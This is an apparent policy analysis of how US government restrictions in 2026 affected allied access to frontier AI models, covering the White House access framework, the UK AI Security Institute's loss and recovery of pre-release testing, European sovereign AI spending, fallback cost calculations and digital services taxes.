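Afek Shamir, an analyst at RAND Europe, disputed how much Europe had lost. He wrote on 19 June, while the models were still off, that Washington and Anthropic would probably reach an agreement, because the order also stopped Anthropic's foreign staff from working on its models. Until then, he argued, other models could do most of the same work, since OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was comparable and free of controls, and open-weight models were only months behind. He noted that many businesses already chose cheaper Chinese models over the best American ones, and that European public services did not yet depend on leading American models as they did on American cloud services.

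He was right about June. Access returned eleven days after he wrote, and Anthropic's older models had stayed online throughout. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days when it became unavailable, so hardly anyone could have come to depend on it. Al Carns, a Labour MP and former armed forces minister, wrote that British hospitals had been piloting the model. If so, they lost a trial they had barely begun and could easily return to what they had used the week before.

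Shamir's argument is weaker on substitutes, because the best substitute was also American, and a week after his essay Washington limited the release of OpenAI's next models too. If the same government can hold back both companies' products, a European firm that signs with Anthropic and OpenAI is still exposed to that government's decisions. Open-weight models avoid that risk, but the July tests of Kimi K3 showed how far they trailed in security work, and Shamir made an exception for some cyber-defence uses.

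The journalist Alys Key was more worried about repetition. Key (2026) argues in *What Trump’s Anthropic AI ban means for Britain* that frequent blocks would always leave British firms that build on American models a step behind their American rivals. Shamir agreed that the harm would grow if the restrictions lasted and the gap between American models and the alternatives widened, but thought neither was likely soon. Washington restricted two developers' models within a month, more often than he seems to have expected, though both restrictions ended in under three weeks.

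Shamir suggested that Europe could gain influence by hosting the data centres that American AI companies badly need. The US government could still cut off European access. The June order applied to Anthropic as a company and covered foreign users wherever they were, so Anthropic would have had to block Europeans even if its model had run on servers in France. Hosting would help only if the American companies stood to lose so much in Europe that they could persuade their own government not to cut off access.

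## Access by government list, July to December 2026

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for Anthropic's models on 30 June. The White House kept a say in who receives new models first through a voluntary procedure that President Trump had ordered on 2 June, before the dispute over Fable 5. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), does not mention allies.

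### The voluntary framework

Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model", based on classified tests of its hacking ability. The developer can then give the federal government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", whom officials help to choose. Everyone else gets the model later, if the developer releases it to the public.

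The government's 30 days come before the partners' early access, and the order does not limit how long partners may have exclusive access. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 partners had 13 days. If the government took its full 30 days with a similar model and partners again had 13, ordinary customers in both Tokyo and Ohio would get it about six weeks after officials in Washington. But an Ohio bank probably has a better chance than a Tokyo bank of becoming a partner. The order tells agencies to help operators of critical infrastructure, such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, get access to AI security tools.

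On 3 August a White House official said the framework was complete, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The White House did not publish it, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would see the details. Staff discussed it with some of those companies on 4 August, and people briefed on the meetings described part of it to Axios. It covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, but it does not clearly define either condition. While the government reviews a model, the developer has to limit its own employees' access, store the model in a high-security environment and log everyone who uses it. Officials from across the administration review the models, so an ally that wants a faster review has no obvious office to contact.

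The framework excludes open models and does not restrict them after release, so an ally can run American open-weight models on its own machines without being on the list.

Officials also encouraged companies to hand over models as close to public release as possible. That is sensible because test results for an early version may not hold for the finished one. But it leaves little time before release for anyone who has to wait for the Americans to finish, which in September included the British government's testers.

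### Who chooses the trusted partners

In mid-July CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the administration had begun to dictate which organisations could use the latest frontier models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). Until then, Anthropic had chosen the members of Project Glasswing, and OpenAI those of Daybreak, its own cyber-defence programme. According to Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (2026), both lists now needed government approval through a programme called Gold Eagle.

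A White House official told CNBC that the White House did not approve private companies' AI releases, and Benzinga's *Trump Administration Seeks Control Over Who Gets OpenAI and Anthropic’s Most Powerful* quotes an official as saying that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies". These denials could be literally true even if CNBC's sources were right. The executive order rules out a mandatory licence for releasing a model but lets officials help choose the early partners, so the government can influence who has a model in its first weeks without approving its release.

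It is less clear whether a company can refuse. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, calls the framework "voluntary" in name only. The best evidence is from June, when Anthropic kept Fable 5 running after officials asked it to withdraw the model, and received an export order within hours. Two weeks later OpenAI accepted the limits on GPT-5.6, which both it and the administration considered "on par" with Mythos, according to Gold's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that this was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI could have refused without breaking any law, but it had just seen Anthropic receive an export order.

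The criteria for becoming a trusted partner are still secret. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, complained in August that the government would not disclose the partners, the criteria for evaluating models or the companies taking part. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* reported that membership might be among the most sought-after in corporate America, but that companies did not know how the programme worked. The Information reported in November that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

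The U.S. government has not named any foreign government or company as a trusted partner. When Axios asked in August whether foreign governments might qualify, the EU declined to comment and Britain did not respond. The best evidence of foreign access is Anthropic's September announcement of Mythos 5.1, which made the model available only to "a set of U.S. organizations". Anthropic was working with the government to add more American and international partners. Glasswing had added members from more than 15 countries in June, so its foreign members evidently had to wait for the new version.

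ENISA got Mythos 5, the previous version, in September. If CNBC's sources were right, the American government must have approved the access. A foreign public body could therefore get a restricted model, but not yet the newest one.

### Britain's testers lose access

Britain had more to lose than most allies, because the leading developers had voluntarily let its AI Security Institute (AISI) test their models before release since the institute's creation in 2023. *Britain can’t ban its way to AI power* (Dacombe, 2026) described this as a system of patronage that depended on the "good grace" of the American companies and, British officials now suspected, of the American government.

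On 9 September, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) and *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reported that Anthropic had left the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) out of its testing for the first time. This first looked like the company's decision, but on 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the American government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that a British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg on 25 September. Trump had met the new British prime minister, Andy Burnham, at the United Nations on 22 September.

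The White House has not disclosed when it made the request. Anthropic left AISI out at least two weeks before the request became public, so it either had received the request by early September or was already keeping the model in the United States for a related reason. Politico wrote only that Anthropic appeared to have agreed to it.

A senior American official told Politico that the United States wanted to review new models first so it could secure its own systems before sharing the models with partners. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reported the same reason. A model that finds unknown software flaws is dangerous to anyone who hasn't repaired them, so a government has good reason to want time to patch its own networks. But AISI wanted to test the model, not pass it on. Keeping it from AISI would make American networks safer only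 if the model, or knowledge of the flaws it found, might leak from there. That fear would be odd, since the United States already trusts Britain with most of its signals intelligence.

The official also gave a simpler reason, "because they're American companies", and said the practice was already policy for every new frontier model. It can't have been policy for long, since AISI had worked on Fable 5 before its June launch. The Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026) reported that Trump had also said "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models. He may therefore have objected to foreign testers whatever the state of American networks.

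Britain's best argument for access was AISI's record, which included tests of Mythos Preview and joint work with American government testers in July. A second team can find weaknesses that the first missed, which helps both governments. AISI could do this after the Americans had tested, and the White House was only asking Britain to wait. But waiting can amount to exclusion if the American tests end just before the release, because customers will already have the model by the time AISI finds a weakness.

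### How Britain regained access

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its decision. American developers could again give AISI early access without getting into trouble with the administration, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). According to Butcher's summary of the Telegraph report, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026), the reversal covered unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. British officials had apparently needed Washington's consent even to test models from DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London.

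Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed the reversal on 12 October, saying that AISI would keep its access to models before release (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately reply to Reuters' questions about it.

The Telegraph credited behind-the-scenes lobbying by Narayan. This is plausible, but the White House may have had other reasons to change its mind. It had asked the companies to wait only until American testers had finished, and the framework gives those testers up to 30 days. The Telegraph published its story about a month after the first reports that Anthropic had left AISI out, so the tests of Mythos 5.1 may have ended by then. That would not explain why Washington also cleared AISI to see later models. The administration was also becoming more interested in safety.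 Two days before the Telegraph's report, Trump's new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models.

Lobbying probably helped because Britain was asking for little. In June Keir Starmer's government asked for Britain to be exempt from the export order, but the request failed. In the autumn Britain wanted a small group of official testers to see models under agreed conditions. Washington could agree to this without giving any British bank or hospital early access, and it might learn something from the test results.

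Britain openly supported AI regulation rather than keeping quiet to regain access. Burnham had promised at the UN to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to pursue common international safety standards. The day after the Telegraph's report, Narayan was due to argue in a speech that frontier laboratories could not be left to regulate themselves, whereas Trump thought American developers should largely regulate themselves. Narayan would hardly have planned that speech if Washington had made agreement on regulation a condition of access.

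According to Butcher, the British government also planned to use frontier AI to defend its departments against cyber-attacks. Since most of the suitable models are American, Britain was preparing to depend more on the suppliers that had just cut off its testers. The plan is good evidence of how the dispute affected British behaviour, although officials may have drawn it up before September.

Britain still has no public guarantee of access. The White House had stopped AISI's access by asking two companies to cut it off, without a regulation or published decision, and it could do the same again.

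### The accord of September

On 29 September, between the request to the companies and its reversal, Trump presided over the signing of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments by AI companies. Butcher described it as self-regulation. Reuters reported in December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

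These measures could help allied customers indirectly, because a developer with better controls is less likely to have its models stolen or misused. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at AISI, told the Guardian in October that the companies' security would not stop a hostile state from stealing their models. If he is right, keeping a model from a few British testers does much less to protect it than improving the company's security. But none of the measures Reuters described gives allies access to a model. If auditors satisfy Washington, American officials might see less need for AISI's tests.

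### NATO, Canada and those still waiting

Access to American models came up only in informal conversations when NATO's leaders met in Ankara in July. In November OpenAI granted NATO access to its advanced cybersecurity AI, and Anthropic had already made the alliance a Glasswing partner. Military ties most likely explain this access. The United States is a member of NATO, American officers hold some of its top commands, and an attacker inside its networks could reach American secrets. Helping NATO therefore also serves the White House's stated purpose in September of securing American systems. But granting access to NATO as an organisation does not by itself give its members' cyber-defence agencies the same tools.

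In October Britain and Canada formed a partnership on AI security. Both belong to the Five Eyes intelligence group, and both depend on American companies for the most capable models. The partnership could let Canada learn from British testing, and the two countries may have more to offer Washington together than separately. But it can't replace access to the models, because Britain has no results of its own to share if Washington or a developer keeps its AI Security Institute from testing a model.

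Allied users regained access in very different ways:

| Who | Access by December 2026 | What probably secured it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary customers in allied countries | Fable 5 from 1 July, GPT-5.6 from 9 July | Washington lifted its restrictions for everyone |
| ENISA | Mythos 5 from September | Months of talks with Anthropic and Washington |
| AISI | Unreleased models again from October | Useful testing and ministerial lobbying |
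| NATO | OpenAI's cybersecurity AI from November | Military ties |

Of the three public bodies, only AISI regained something Washington had taken away. It also seems to have got the best terms, since it can see models before release. ENISA had no similar testing record with the American companies. The EU's large market may have helped ENISA get access, but it didn't make the process quick.

A military alliance with the United States does not guarantee access. South Korea is a treaty ally and hosts American troops, yet the White House had Anthropic cut off SK Telecom in June over its alleged Chinese ties. Shared networks and useful testing, neither of which a telephone company can offer, seem to count for more.

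The allied organisations still waiting mostly want restricted models for their own defence. They include national cyber agencies and regional power companies. They can buy the public models, but to get the restricted ones early they have to persuade a developer to give them access and, if CNBC's sources are right, win approval from American officials whose criteria they cannot see. The companies on Glasswing's foreign list are in a better position, but when Mythos 5.1 came out, American partners still got it before they did.

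## Sovereign AI programmes before and after June 2026

An ally that could not count on a place on an American list could also pay for AI of its own. Most large allies had started doing so well before the order of 12 June 2026. These were their main programmes:

| Who | Announced | Money | Computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | February 2025; bids invited July 2026 | €1 billion committed, to be matched by member states; about €30 billion hoped for | Up to seven sites, about 600,000 chips |
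| France | February 2025 | €109 billion, mostly private pledges | Data centres, including a campus planned at one gigawatt |
| Germany | November 2025 | About €1 billion, from Deutsche Telekom and Nvidia | Up to 10,000 chips |
| Britain | January to July 2025 | About £2 billion of public money | Twentyfold increase in public capacity by 2030 |
| Canada | December 2024 | C$2 billion, and C$926 million more in November 2025 | A public supercomputer and subsidised data centres |
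| Japan | November 2024 | More than ¥10 trillion by 2030, for chips as well as AI | No single target |
| South Korea | August to October 2025 | About ₩10 trillion in the 2026 budget | 260,000 Nvidia chips, 50,000 of them for the government |

The order cannot have started any of these programmes, though it may have led governments to enlarge them or to turn promises into money.

The sums are hard to compare. Japan's includes large subsidies for chip factories. France's consists mostly of what investors, many of them foreign, said they would spend on data centres there. South Korea's is the firmest, because its parliament had approved the money. The Korean government also chose five teams in 2025 to build a national model, one of them led by SK Telecom, which Anthropic cut off at the White House's request in June 2026.

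Companies could also scale back their plans. OpenAI reportedly paused a British data-centre project earlier in 2026, citing regulatory uncertainty and energy costs (Birchall, 2026, *This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be*).

### The EU's gigafactories

The EU has the largest public plan, and its documents show what came before the order. The Commission announced the plan for gigafactories, very large AI data centres, in February 2025. An informal call drew 77 proposals, according to ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories*. The Council of the EU's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173 as regards EuroHPC* (2025) records that the Commission proposed the legal basis on 15 July 2025 and that governments were preparing their common position that December. In an early document, EuroHPC JU, the EU body that runs Europe's shared supercomputers, planned the formal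 call for "February 2026 or later".

The call was not a reply to Washington, although it came on 30 July, seven weeks after the order.

The EU's call for AI gigafactories has room for four sites with at least 75,000 advanced chips each and three with at least 100,000 (Open Future, *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories*, 2026). Germany, Greece, Portugal, Italy and Spain are backing the largest (Haeck, *EU launches €30B push to build 7 massive AI data centers*, 2026). Selection is due in early 2027 and operation within 18 months (EuroHPC JU, *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call*, 2026), so the sites should open in the second half of 2028 if the schedule holds.

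Very little of the €30 billion is certain. The Commission hopes private investors will provide €20 billion and public budgets €10 billion. Open Future, a European think tank, explains in *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026) that the EU promises to buy computing time once a site is running, rather than pay for construction. These purchases would be worth up to 17 per cent of the cost of the computing equipment, and member states must at least match them. The EU has committed €1 billion from its current budget. Another €4 billion depends on the long-term budget that starts in 2028, which governments have yet to agree. With matching national money, about €2 billion of public funding is firm, or 7 per cent of the €30 billion.

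The Commission announced the plan in February 2025 with four sites and a €20 billion fund, and it had grown by the time of the call. Some of the growth may have come after the order, but it is in money that nobody has committed.

Bidders and governments were also slow. The Commission moved the deadline for gigafactory bids from 12 November to 3 December after receiving none, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). The lack of bids means little, since companies often bid at the last moment. On 5 November EuroHPC JU postponed the deadline for one of the two groups of sites again, to 4 February 2027. Its *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) attributes the delay to member states needing time to finish their budgets and commit money. Many parliaments vote on budgets in the autumn, so a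 late commitment doesn't mean a government has refused. Still, five months after politicians across Europe had called for independence, some of their governments had not yet committed their share of the money.

### What changed after the order

On 3 June, nine days before the order, the European Commission proposed two laws, the Chips Act 2.0 and the Cloud and AI Development Act. The cloud law is meant to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years. The Commission's *Commission proposes tech sovereignty package to strengthen Europe's digital autonomy and resilience* (2026) already described Europe's heavy dependence on foreign suppliers.

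The package came with a target of €422 billion in investment. Open Future's *European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026) breaks this down into €200 billion for data centres, €120 billion for chips, €100 billion for cloud, AI and gigafactories, and €2 billion for open-source software. The Commission hopes to attract most of this money, chiefly from private investors. Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, reports that the Commission had not confirmed how to finance the investments and that only about a tenth of public cloud contracts would carry a strong European sovereignty standard. The economist Cristina Caffarra, who leads an industry campaign for European technology, called the package "very feeble" and blamed pressure from Washington.

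EU leaders held their first in-depth discussion of AI in Dublin on 13 November. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, told them that Europe needed at least €500 billion for technological sovereignty and promised a financing proposal for their next meeting, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). Her figure is nearly a fifth higher than the June target, if the two cover the same things, but she announced no new money. Mistral's Arthur Mensch and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton briefed the leaders as the gigafactory plan was stalling (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc's first AI summit*).

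France acted fastest. Its prime minister announced the Mistral and Palantir decisions on 16 June, though he had probably prepared both earlier. The extra €650 million that his economy minister mentioned that day may also have been planned earlier, because governments rarely find that much money in four days.

Nolan reported on 16 June that Mistral was in talks to raise $3.5 billion at a valuation of $23.2 billion, two thirds above its September 2025 valuation. Investors rarely agree to a round this large over a weekend, so the order probably helped Mistral in talks that had already begun. A final valuation well above $23.2 billion would be better evidence that the order helped.

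The merger of the Canadian developer Cohere with Germany's Aleph Alpha also came too early to be a reaction to the order. A week after the order, Shamir already cited the merger as an example of middle powers investing in one another.

The clearest change since June is in how European leaders talk about AI and the level at which they discuss it. Committed budgets have changed much less, although that could shift with the budget starting in 2028, which the leaders are still negotiating.

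### How far behind the money and the models are

Meta expected to invest $125 billion in 2026, mostly in data centres. Shamir points out that this is more than Germany's defence budget. The €30 billion that the EU hopes for is about $34 billion at July's exchange rate, or roughly a hundred days of Meta's investment. The €1 billion that the EU has committed would cover a little over three days. Anthropic agreed in May to pay a competitor $1.25 billion a month, more than the EU's whole commitment, to rent computing power.

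Money alone does not determine who builds the best models, though. Meta's models still trail those of OpenAI and Anthropic, and Chinese developers have come fairly close to American ones with fewer and worse chips.

Open-weight models are generally some months behind the best American ones, but the gap depends on the task. *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge* (Kitson, 2026) relays reports that GLM 5.2, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, matched leading American models on certain cybersecurity benchmarks. But in British and American government tests in July, another Chinese model, Kimi K3, was far behind the best closed models at building exploits. The government tests deserve more weight because they measured whether a model could finish an attack.

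Mistral, Europe's best developer, has not kept pace with OpenAI or the Chinese company DeepSeek, according to McNeil (2026) in *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*. A European government that wants the strongest model it can run on its own machines will therefore usually end up with a Chinese one.

### Which buyers have switched

Some companies have turned to Chinese models, but the best-known cases are weak evidence of how allies react. Kitson's examples are Lindy, an American start-up that moved all its traffic to DeepSeek, and Coinbase and Shopify, which run Chinese open-weight models alongside others. Only Shopify, which is Canadian, is from an allied country. All three wanted to cut costs, and would have had that reason even if Washington had imposed no restrictions.

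In a survey by the cloud company CUDO Compute, which Birchall cites, 46 per cent of British organisations said that geopolitical instability was pushing them to keep AI work in their home market, but 43 per cent said that cost and performance still outweighed sovereignty. CUDO sells computing power, so it has a commercial interest in the first figure. Marc Warner, who runs the British AI company Faculty, told Birchall that most executives he speaks to still put cost and performance first.

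Sales are better evidence of European demand for American models than opinions are. Anthropic said that its revenue in Europe, the Middle East and Africa had grown more than ninefold in the year before the order. European companies were becoming more dependent on American models while their governments were drafting sovereignty laws. Figures for the second half of 2026 would show whether growth slowed after June, but a slowdown alone would be hard to interpret because growth this fast rarely lasts a second year.

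Public bodies had begun to move away from American software before June 2026, but mostly from older kinds of software than AI. Nolan mentions that the European Parliament had replaced Google's search engine with Qwant, a French one, and that Germany, France and the Netherlands had taken some public services off Microsoft.

Relying on a Chinese model carries its own supplier risk. *AI's new gatekeepers* (Li 2026) describes both Washington and Beijing as tightening control over frontier models. China has required registration and security reviews for public AI services at home since 2023, and in 2020 it added recommendation algorithms to its list of restricted exports, which gave it a say over any sale of TikTok. Beijing cannot recall weights that a Dutch ministry has already downloaded, but it could order Chinese developers to stop publishing new ones, which would leave the ministry with an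 increasingly outdated fallback.

### What an American order can still reach

A country that wants reliable access to AI has to consider chips, data centres, models and staff separately, because the US government's power over each differs.

Chips are the weakest point. *AI Chips and Systems for EU Compute Infrastructure*, a presentation by a Commission official (Ceccarelli, 2026), puts Europe's dependence on foreign AI chips and systems at about 100 per cent and lists export controls among the dangers. The gigafactories will not change this soon. To secure chips for them, the Commission signed letters of intent with the American companies AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm, as a follow-up to the EU's trade deal with the United States (*EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity*). These letters would not override an American licence requirement.

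But a chip ban works more slowly than cutting off a hosted model, which stops the same evening. Chips already installed in Finland would keep running. Their owner would first notice the lack of repairs and software updates, and after a few years the lack of replacements.

A data centre's sovereignty depends on who runs it. An American order does not bind a Finnish operator in the same way as it binds Amazon or Microsoft, which are subject to American law even when their servers are in Europe. But the EU's call lets global cloud companies be the first large customers of a gigafactory, and Open Future quotes the tender as saying that their services "may not be subject to the overall conditions of sovereignty". The Commission presumably allowed this because European demand alone might not fill the sites at first. Even a gigafactory that opens on schedule could therefore spend its early years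 mostly serving the companies that Europe wants to depend on less.

Washington can withdraw a closed American model at once, as it did in June, but it cannot withdraw a copy of a model's weights or a French company's own model.

US restrictions can affect where AI staff work. The June order covered Anthropic's foreign employees. If it had lasted, some of them might have gone home, which would have benefited Europe. The United States can also restrict the work its own citizens do abroad. Since October 2022 it has required Americans to get a licence before helping Chinese factories make advanced chips. It could legally do the same for Americans working at a laboratory in Paris, though that would be a drastic step against an ally.

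### When a fallback pays for itself

Hedging against a cut-off costs money every year, and the cut-off may never come. Whether hedging is worthwhile depends on the yearly probability of a cut-off, and a simple calculation gives the break-even probability.

Take an invented national agency that spends €20 million a year on machines and staff to keep an open-weight model ready. Assume that losing its American model would cost it €40 million a month, and that the fallback would prevent three quarters of the damage, or €30 million a month. The fallback breaks even when

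yearly cost = chance of a cut-off per year × length in months × loss prevented per month.

The fallback prevents a loss of €90 million in a three-month outage. Dividing €20 million by €90 million gives 22 per cent, so the agency should pay for the fallback if it expects such an outage more than about once every four and a half years. The last column below shows an agency that relies on the model twice as heavily, which doubles the monthly loss.

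| Length of outage | Break-even yearly chance, loss of €40 million a month | The same, loss of €80 million a month |
|---|---|---|
| 18 days, as in June 2026 | 111% (never pays) | 56% |
| 3 months | 22% | 11% |
| 12 months | 5.6% | 2.8% |

The chance of a long outage justifies this fallback for the first agency. Outages like the one in June would not, even if they happened every year. June is poor evidence of how likely a long outage is, because a future order might spare American customers.

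The calculation does not account for losses changing during a long outage. They may fall as staff find substitutes, or rise as competitors with better models pull ahead. It also leaves out any money the fallback might save in normal times by handling routine work more cheaply. The most important assumption is that the fallback prevents three quarters of losses, which the July tests suggest is too high for cyber-defence. If it prevented only a quarter of the agency's losses, every figure in the table would triple.

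### Build, pool or bargain

The case for building a frontier model begins with the agencies that a fallback model serves worst. If the best models find software flaws that others miss, an attacker with one can breach the defences of a country without one, and that country can catch up only when the country that owns the model allows it. Chinese developers have also shown that a latecomer can get close to the frontier without American-sized budgets. Shamir thinks Europe is unlikely to succeed in the near term, but he wants it to try because he expects independence to become necessary.

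However, GlobalCapital's *Europe must bolster capital markets in response to US AI interventions* calls it "fanciful" to expect European firms to close the gap soon. It blames Europe's reliance on bank loans, which limits borrowing for data centres. Electricity can also cost two or three times as much in the EU as in the United States or China, according to the Commission report that McNeil cites. Chinese developers may owe part of their progress to distilling American models, which a country without access to those models could not do, so China's example is less encouraging than it looks. Galileo took almost two decades but had a fixed target, whereas the best AI model of 2028 will be out of date by 2030.

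The opposite view is that most of the economy never needs the best model. Sandra Wachter, who studies technology and regulation at Oxford, told Nolan that Europe should develop smaller and more efficient models, and questioned whether a gap of a few percentage points was worth an all-out race. This is a strong argument for hospitals, tax offices and most companies, and smaller models cost a tiny fraction of what an all-out race would. It is much weaker where there is an adversary, as when a bank defends itself against attackers, who may need to find only one flaw that its defenders missed.

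Pooling would make either course cheaper for each country. Shamir suggests following the model of the Eurofighter, the combat aircraft that four European countries bought together, and the German member of the European Parliament Sergey Lagodinsky wants the EU to share computing power with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain. A small test is under way in the Nordic and Baltic countries, where Estonia and Latvia could hardly afford a gigafactory alone. Nokia, Telia, Nscale, Verda and Skeleton announced on 16 November that they would bid for one gigafactory spread over sites in Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden, with Nokia's network connecting them (Stan (2026), in *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*).

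Countries that pool money also quarrel over where to spend it, as Germany and Italy did over Galileo. The EU expects its gigafactories to be in at least seven member states. Spreading 600,000 chips over seven countries makes it easier to get votes for the budget, but a developer training one very large model would rather have most of them in one place. The spread hardly matters for running existing models, and it makes a failure at any one site less serious. The plan is therefore better suited to providing a fallback than to overtaking OpenAI, although the Commission promotes it for both.

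Some want allies to use what the United States needs from them as leverage. ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, and Japan, South Korea and Taiwan supply other essential parts of the chip supply chain. Shamir argues that Washington cannot withhold models for long from the countries whose components and customers make those models possible. In principle, this leverage is the best answer to a hostile cut-off because using it would harm the United States, and because ASML's machines already exist, unlike a European frontier model.

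Withholding ASML's machines would be a clumsy way for the Netherlands to put pressure on Washington. The machines contain American parts, which gives Washington legal power over some of ASML's exports, and replacing such parts was already hard for the makers of "ITAR-free" satellites. The factories that make Nvidia's chips already have their machines, so stopping new deliveries would do little at first, though stopping servicing would hurt sooner. Either step would also hurt Taiwan before California, and Europe's own gigafactories need the same chips. A Dutch government might still gain some influence from the possibility without ever threatening it, because American officials know they would be provoking the country that supplies these machines.

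Negotiated access is the least ambitious option, but it has been the most successful so far. It worked for Britain's testers and the EU's cybersecurity agency, though it took staff time and patience. It is also the only way to get the strongest tools for cyber-defence now, because every alternative would take years. However, a request from the White House can undo it, as Britain found in September.

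Governments can combine these courses, and the cheap ones work well together. A government can negotiate for the few restricted models its defenders need and keep a modest open-weight fallback for services that must not stop. The fallback also helps in the negotiation, because a ministry that can work without an American model for six months does not have to accept the first terms offered.

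## Digital taxes and tariff threats, 2018 to 2026

Most allies have no frontier model to bargain with, but they have customers whom American technology companies want. Several allies tax the revenue these companies earn from those customers, and American governments have threatened tariffs over such taxes since 2019. President Trump renewed these threats during the dispute over Fable 5. On 15 June 2026 he threatened a 100 per cent tariff on French wine over France's digital tax. On 26 June, the day Washington let some American institutions use Mythos 5 again, he threatened the same tariff on all goods from any country that imposed such a tax.

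### How the taxes work

Countries normally tax a company's profits where it has offices, staff or patents. A search engine can therefore earn a great deal from advertisers who want to reach British users while reporting most of the profit in Ireland or California. A digital services tax (DST) instead taxes the revenue that comes from a country's users, whatever profit the company reports there.

The British and French taxes are similar:

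| | Britain | France |
|---|---|---|
| Rate | 2% | 3% |
| In force from | April 2020 | January 2019 |
| Taxed activities | Social media, search engines, online marketplaces | Targeted advertising, sale of user data for advertising, platforms that connect users with one another |
| Worldwide revenue needed | £500 million from these activities | €750 million from these activities |
| Domestic revenue needed | £25 million | €25 million |

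Britain also exempts the first £25 million of domestic revenue. A company that earned £1 billion from British users of its search engine would therefore pay 2 per cent of £975 million, or £19.5 million. The tax would equal 6.5 per cent of its profit if it made £300 million on that revenue, and 39 per cent if it made only £50 million. The usual economic objection to taxing revenue is that it takes a larger share of profit from companies with lower margins. Britain softens this effect by reducing the charge for activities with very thin margins and charging nothing on those that lose money.

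The British government's *Digital Services Tax Review* describes the tax as an interim measure until countries agree globally on how to divide the right to tax the companies it covers. *UK Eyes 2027 For Global Deal To Replace Digital Taxes* (Pinner, 2025) reports that a deal requiring Britain to repeal the tax could come around 2027. The tax raises more than £800 million a year, according to the law firm RPC's *No Retreat on UK Digital Services Tax*.

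### Whether the taxes cover AI

Most paid AI services probably fall outside both taxes. In Britain, this depends on whether an AI assistant counts as a search engine. The Finance Act's *Digital services tax* part (2020) lists search engines but leaves the term largely undefined, so the tax authority, HMRC, relies on its ordinary meaning. HMRC's *DST16200* describes a search engine as a service whose core purpose is to let people search for webpages or information across the internet. *DST16400* explains why a search box on a single website doesn't count.

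An assistant that writes code and drafts letters has a wider purpose than search, even if it often looks things up on the web. But people increasingly ask assistants questions they used to type into Google, and HMRC could argue that some products have become search engines. Its easiest case would be a product sold mainly for finding and summarising webpages. Advertisements beside AI-written answers in an ordinary search engine are part of the engine's revenue, so Britain should already be taxing them.

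Businesses that pay to send prompts to a hosted model are buying something close to cloud computing. Britain's digital services tax leaves out cloud data services, according to TaxWatch, a British group that studies corporate taxation. Even if HMRC decided that an assistant was a search engine, a developer that lost money on it would owe nothing under the tax.

France's digital tax applies to targeted advertising and to fees for connecting users, so a monthly subscription to an AI assistant should fall outside it. The tax would cover advertisements inside the assistant if the company chose them using what it knew about the user.

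Newer taxes could cover more, but the usual model has a similar list of activities. In March 2018 the European Commission proposed an EU-wide tax of 3 per cent on advertising, intermediary platforms and sales of user data. It failed because EU tax laws need every member state's agreement, and a few, including Ireland and Sweden, opposed it. The European Parliament has since called for an EU-wide digital levy to help fund the EU budget. If legislators copied the 2018 list, the levy would not cover most of what Anthropic and OpenAI sell. To tax those sales, they would have to add AI subscriptions or model access by name and get all 27 governments to agree.

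National governments can act sooner, and Belgium and Poland both announced plans for their own digital taxes in 2025. About half of the European members of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, have proposed, announced or adopted a digital services tax, according to the Tax Foundation, an American research group cited in CBS News' *Trump vows immediate 100% tariff if countries levy digital services tax*.

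### The first American cases

The United States opened its first case against a digital tax on 10 July 2019, the day before the French parliament gave the tax final approval. It used Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows tariffs in response to foreign practices that are unreasonable or discriminatory and burden American commerce. A practice can be "unreasonable" under this law without breaking any trade agreement. Broadbent, Balbontin and colleagues (2026) write in *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* that the government needs less evidence of harm than under other American trade laws.

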